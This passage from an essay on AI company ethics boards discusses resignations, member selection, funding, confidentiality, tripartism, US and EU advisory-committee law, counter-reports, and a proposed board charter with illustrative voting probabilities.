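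The rival consultation produced a public record of concerns that the official survey had largely left out, and its organizers got that record to people who could use it. It is not clear whether any of them did use it. Rasmussen and Reher's results suggest that Canadians who heard about an industry-heavy task force would think less of the process even if the strategy included the protections that campaigners wanted. But the rival consultation was unbalanced too, since people who distrusted the government's approach were probably the most likely to respond.

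### When does a resignation inform the public?

A resignation is strong evidence that a board is a sham only if the member would probably have stayed on a sound one. Suppose half of all boards are shams. A patient member resigns from 60 per cent of the shams and 5 per cent of the sound boards, so her resignation raises the probability that her board is a sham from 50 to 92 per cent. Another member, who leaves at the first disagreement, resigns from 90 per cent of the shams and 60 per cent of the sound boards, so his resignation raises the probability only to 60 per cent.

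Outsiders can judge a member's patience by whether she stayed after earlier defeats, as Axon's board members did. Mecole Jordan-McBride's resignation was especially informative because she had voted for the police trial of the drone, so nobody could attribute her resignation to hostility to the drone.

A member who has seen the company's plans can reveal something new. Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from Google's council before it met and gave almost no explanation, so the public learned little about Google from his decision. If Facebook's US board members had resigned when Accountable Tech urged them to, they would have shown that they agreed with the company's critics, but could not have reported how Facebook treated the board's rulings, because the board had not yet issued any.

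A member also needs to be free to explain herself. If she leaves for unspecified "personal reasons", or has promised to keep everything confidential, the public has to guess. Axon's former members were free to discuss the drone once the company had announced it.

Access Now's exit only partly meets these conditions. The group had spent a year inside the Partnership and could publish its reasons for leaving, but it wanted a ban that the Partnership was never likely to support. Its departure is therefore better evidence that the two were badly matched than that the Partnership was a sham. Access Now's report that it had seen no change in the companies is more useful evidence.

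Even an informative resignation may not persuade many people. Participants in Schiff and colleagues' study tended to side with whichever authority reached the conclusion they preferred, and people may react to a resignation the same way. But a resignation can influence a company without persuading most of the public. Most Americans had probably never heard of Axon's ethics board when nine of its members left, and the company still paused the drone project within days.

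## Which rules let critics stay and be heard?

A written rule might have removed the causes of several of the resignations and refusals described so far. For example, Axon gave its board two days' notice of the school drone, and New York's task force never got its list of algorithms. Nobody has run two boards side by side under different rules, so the evidence for each rule comes mostly from failures at bodies that lacked it.

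In 2023, Schuett and colleagues gave AI companies an early list of options for designing a board. They grouped a founder's decisions under the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making and resources. They thought most choices depended on the company and recommended no single design. Because they aimed to reduce risks from AI rather than to keep critics on a board, some of their options look different to a critic.

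### Choosing members

A company that picks every member can fill the board with friends or, as Google did, name a member its own staff will not accept. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should choose the first members. The board would then fill its own vacancies, so that the company could not change the board's direction over time. But people tend to choose successors like themselves, so a board that starts without critics may never get any. Letting outside groups nominate some members solves that problem, but it adds people with whom the company never wanted to share its plans.

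Schuett and colleagues would let a board remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the member's decisions. This protects outspoken members, though it also makes tiresome ones hard to remove. The size of the majority needs care because, on a board of twelve with three critics, a three-quarters rule would let the other nine expel all three.

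The share of critics matters because colleagues can easily outvote a lone critic and, as Wikipedia's editors found, wear her down. Too many critics can prevent decisions if approval requires a large majority. In the earlier example of a twelve-member board that needed eight votes to approve a system, four committed opponents cut the chance of approval to 17 per cent. With three opponents, the chance would be 44 per cent, or 74 per cent if seven votes were enough.

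If members have no fixed term, the company can remove them whenever it wants. A term that the company can renew is not much better, because members who want another one have a reason to please the company as their term nears its end. A single term removes that reason, but members then leave just as they have come to understand the company.

### Money, documents and staff

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use a board's funding as leverage, and they prefer indirect payment, for example through a trust like Meta's. They also mention that philanthropists could fund a board, though donors have their own opinions about AI. They suggest that an external board could serve several companies, as Meta's board hopes to, and so build up more expertise. Protected funding is a burden for a young company, because it can't spend that money on anything else.

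Early access to plans lets critics change a product while changes are still easy to make, but engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect a campaigner to read them. Early access also does little good if the organisation decides what it covers, as San Diego's officials did when they exempted Flock Nova. Giving members a list of everything in development would avoid this second problem.

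Members also need more than one source of information. Schuett and colleagues think management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, so a board should check one against the other. They propose that some members sit in on project meetings and that the board act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. An employee with a safety worry might well find a known critic easier to approach than a manager, but the company might see every such conversation as a leak.

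Members who see products early have to keep some information secret, but secrecy can deter people from joining, as Axon discovered, and prevent a member from explaining why she resigned. Axon's rule, which let members speak once a product was public, is a reasonable start. Letting them also discuss dropped products after a year or two would allow outsiders to count a board's successes, though competitors would learn something too.

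Part-time members cannot keep up with a full-time product team without their own staff, which Axon's board had. Schuett and colleagues add that a board could hire auditors or ask academics to test a model. But staff cost money, and if they do all the reading, they may end up steering the members. Critics from small organisations can also have trouble freeing up staff. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, campaigners told the European Union's AI Office that their funding was uncertain and that they needed predictable timetables to make staff available.

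### Dissents, replies and delays

A critic who loses a vote and cannot publish a dissent must either sign a text she thinks is wrong or leave. Medha Patkar's comment on the dams report shows how a published dissent can keep a critic from leaving. But dissents make the body's message less clear, since a company can quote whichever opinion suits it, and members may work harder on their dissents than on persuading colleagues.

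A duty to respond prevents a company from silently ignoring advice, but Meta's "assessing feasibility" reply of 2025 shows that the rule has to define what counts as a response. A stricter rule would treat anything short of a dated commitment as a refusal. Companies would then probably refuse some proposals they might have accepted with more time.

Power over a launch is the hardest thing to obtain. Schuett and colleagues think boards with binding powers are likely to be more effective, but they expect many companies to oppose creating one, and the law may limit how much authority a company can give away. One compromise on their list would let the company's directors override the board if they reached the same voting majority. Another compromise is a power to delay, which sets the company back some weeks but doesn't cancel the product. OpenAI's safety committee has used such a power at least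 twice, apparently without opposition. Delay can also hurt the public, for instance when the product fixes a security flaw. And if other teams expect the board to catch dangers, they may look less carefully themselves.

A board also has to be able to call its own meetings. Schuett and colleagues point out that members cannot respond properly to an emergency if only the company can convene the board.

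### Tripartism

In *Tripartism*, an article published in 1991 and online in 2018, the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a lasting role for outsiders in regulating industry. They argued that when the same inspectors deal with the same firms for years, the two sides learn to cooperate, but their familiarity also makes capture and corruption easier. The usual remedies, such as rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, discourage cooperation as well as capture.

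Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a public interest group, such as a consumer or environmental organisation. The group would receive the information the regulator has, join the negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

An invented example shows why this makes capture more expensive. Suppose lax enforcement is worth $10 million to a company, which can profitably win over the regulator for $6 million, perhaps through well-paid jobs for retiring officials. If the company must also spend $5 million to win over a group that can see the files, the total rises to $11 million, more than lax enforcement is worth.

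The scheme fails if the group can be bought off cheaply. If a $1 million donation is enough to quiet it, capture costs only $7 million and is worthwhile again. A group that won't compromise also does damage, because a firm gains nothing by cooperating if the group demands prosecution even after the firm has put things right.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the seat. Rivals could expose a group that had become too lenient, or promise better results than one that never compromised. In the example, the company would have to pay each new group, and by the fifth it would have spent more than capture was worth.

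However, somebody has to judge the contest, and a regulator may favour whichever group causes it the least trouble. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a reply to Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they underestimate the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" and that their recommendations are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. An inspector who overlooks late paperwork because a factory has repaired a dangerous machine may look captured, but the workers are safer. A critic who takes part in such negotiations could expose corrupt bargains but might also prevent sensible ones like this.

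### What US law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers committees that advise the president or federal agencies, but not a company's own board. It requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The committees must also give notice of their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available. Judge Murphy relied on the balance rule when he blocked Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s vaccine advisers.

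An earlier case is closer to the dispute about critics. In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr appointed an 18-member commission on policing. All the members were current or former law enforcement officials, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*. Barr told the commission to gather information from civil rights groups, community organisations and defence lawyers, but he gave none of them a seat. The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, asked him to appoint some of them and then sued.

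The government hardly defended the commission's balance and argued mainly that the Act did not apply. In October 2020 Judge John Bates disagreed and halted the commission's work. He wrote that its membership was "precisely the type of imbalance that FACA sought to prevent", according to Courthouse News.

The Fund won its case, but the remedy did not include a seat on the commission. Bates later allowed the Justice Department to publish the commission's report if it either corrected the faults or printed a notice of the legal violations near the front. Barr published the report with the notice in December. Bates (2021), in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr et al*, reasoned that the notice gave the Fund some input "by removing the appearance of legitimacy".

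Most appeals courts that have considered the question think judges can enforce the balance rule. The rule does not entitle every interested group to a seat, and one appeals court decided that a committee did not need an additional representative. Courts also have not settled how far judges may go in undoing appointments. At the October 2026 hearing on Kennedy's advisers, one judge could not tell what authority the order against them was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

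### The European Union's advisory forum

Article 67 of the EU's AI Act creates a forum to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its members must come from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia. The membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large companies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 67 Advisory Forum*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the forum elects two co-chairs under the same criteria, meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. The Commission must consult it when preparing requests for technical standards.

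According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants for two-year terms, which it can renew once. Five public and standards bodies also have permanent places. ECNL, a civil society group with a staff member on the forum, counts 36 members from registered non-profits in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), about a fifth of the 174. If all 179 members could vote, a simple majority would be 90, so these 36 would need votes from 54 others.

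This does not prove that the Commission broke the balance rule, because academics can also represent non-commercial interests. The 36 may not all be critics, since trade associations often register as non-profits. The law requires balance but sets no number, so the Commission has considerable discretion.

Timing has been a bigger problem. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the forum until June 2026. The forum first met on 19 June, according to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, a permanent member (FRA, 2026). By then it had missed much of the discussion about guidelines on prohibited uses and high-risk systems, and about the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. EDRi, a digital rights network, complained in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that the Commission had discussed the Omnibus with "a small group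 of mostly industry representatives". In July, ECNL reported that the forum still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs.

The forum writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and Article 67 doesn't require either body to reply. Critics on the forum therefore have a legal right to a balanced membership, but no right to be consulted early or to receive a reply.

### A seat or a separate report?

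Some critics might be more useful off the board. A campaigner who wants facial recognition banned would find it hard to vote on the conditions for using it, but she can write the strongest case against a particular system. An organisation could pay her group to do this, give it the same documents the board receives and publish the result before the board votes.

Her name would then appear on the objections and not on the board's approval, which makes it harder for a company to use her reputation to gain credibility. She also could not cause gridlock. Like the paired advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, she would have a clear reason to look for faults. Because her objections would be sincere, they should not have the weakness Nemeth found in devil's advocates.

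In return, the critic would give up her vote and the chance to follow a product as its design changes. The product team could also come to treat her report as a formality, answering each point in writing but changing nothing. Publishing the report before the vote may reveal a company's plans to its competitors, so the idea suits public agencies better than companies.

Counter-reports usually arrive too late to test this properly. AI Now's shadow report came out two weeks after New York's official one. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, secretly picked five people to write a report on climate science. The Environmental Protection Agency cited it 22 times in a proposal to repeal the finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. More than 85 scientists quickly published a rebuttal, but the proposal was already out, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s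 Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), a statement from one of the plaintiffs. A judge ruled in January 2026 that the five had been a federal advisory committee and that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully, Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reported. An earlier rebuttal might not have changed the proposal, because an agency that wants a particular answer can ignore a good reply, but it would have given the public both arguments at once.

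Giving a critic a seat on the oversight body is probably better when the harm depends on details that change during development, while a counter-report is probably better when the critic objects to the whole product.

### A charter for a twelve-member board

The following charter is for an AI company that launches several products a year and is willing to try both arrangements. Its numbers are judgment calls that another founder could reasonably change.

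| Rule | Trade-off |
|---|---|
| The company, campaigning groups and affected communities each choose three members, and those nine choose three independent experts. | The company must brief people it would not have picked. |
| Campaigning groups compete for one of the critics' seats each year, in a vote run by the board's trustees. | Groups may compete by being the loudest. |
| Each member serves a single three-year term, and four seats change every year. | Members leave soon after learning how the company works. |
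| Removing a member takes ten votes and a breach of a written code. | Three allies can protect someone who deserves to go. |
| The company keeps three years' budget in a trust, which pays the members and the board's own staff. | The money is unavailable for anything else. |
| Members see a monthly list of everything in development, and any three of them can call in a product for review, up to four times a year. | The critics could use all four reviews themselves. |
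| Confidentiality ends when a product launches, or two years after the company drops it, except for security flaws and personal data. | Competitors learn about abandoned plans. |
| An outside group writes a counter-report on each product under review. Members read it before they vote, and the company publishes it when it announces the product. | The public sees it only after the vote. |
| Any member can publish a dissent beside the board's decision. | The board's message is less clear. |
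| The company replies publicly within 30 days, and anything short of a dated commitment counts as a refusal. | Some proposals get a hasty no. |
| Seven votes delay a product under review by 45 days, once. Urgent security fixes are exempt. | A useful product may reach people late. |

The critics do not have to accept that a product should exist. Removing a critic takes ten votes, so that the nine other members cannot do it by themselves. The yearly contest for a seat, an idea borrowed from tripartism, means a company that won over one critic would soon face another. Someone still has to appoint the first trustees, and if the company does, it keeps some influence over who runs the contest.

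A product launches unless the board votes to delay it, so a tied vote favours the company. Critics make a real concession by accepting this rule, but few companies would sign a charter that let a tie stop a launch.

The critics' influence depends on how many votes a delay requires. Suppose the three critics always vote to delay, while the other nine members vote independently. Each of the nine has a 20 per cent chance of voting to delay a product that worries few people, and a 60 per cent chance of voting to delay one that worries most people.

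| Votes needed to delay | Chance of delay, product that worries few | Chance of delay, product that worries most |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 56% | Over 99% |
| Six | 26% | 97% |
| Seven | 9% | 90% |

With a threshold of five votes, the board would delay more than half of the products that hardly anyone besides the critics minded, and the company would soon stop taking it seriously. With a threshold of seven, it would avoid most of those delays and still delay nine in ten of the worrying products. If open-minded members filled the critics' three seats, the board would delay only 67 per cent of the worrying products, but under 1 per cent of the others. The critics therefore make the board more likely to delay both worrying products and harmless ones. As in the earlier voting example, the figures would change if members influenced one another.

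The rule counts all twelve members, so nobody can block a delay by breaking a quorum. The charter would also need to be a contract between the company and the trust that required the company to pay a fixed sum if it launched during a delay, though a rich company might launch anyway and pay.

A company would probably strike out the power to delay first. A critic could still reasonably join without it if she kept early access to plans and the right to dissent, and the company still had a duty to reply. She would have less reason to join with the power to delay but without early access to plans, because she would not know when to use that power.
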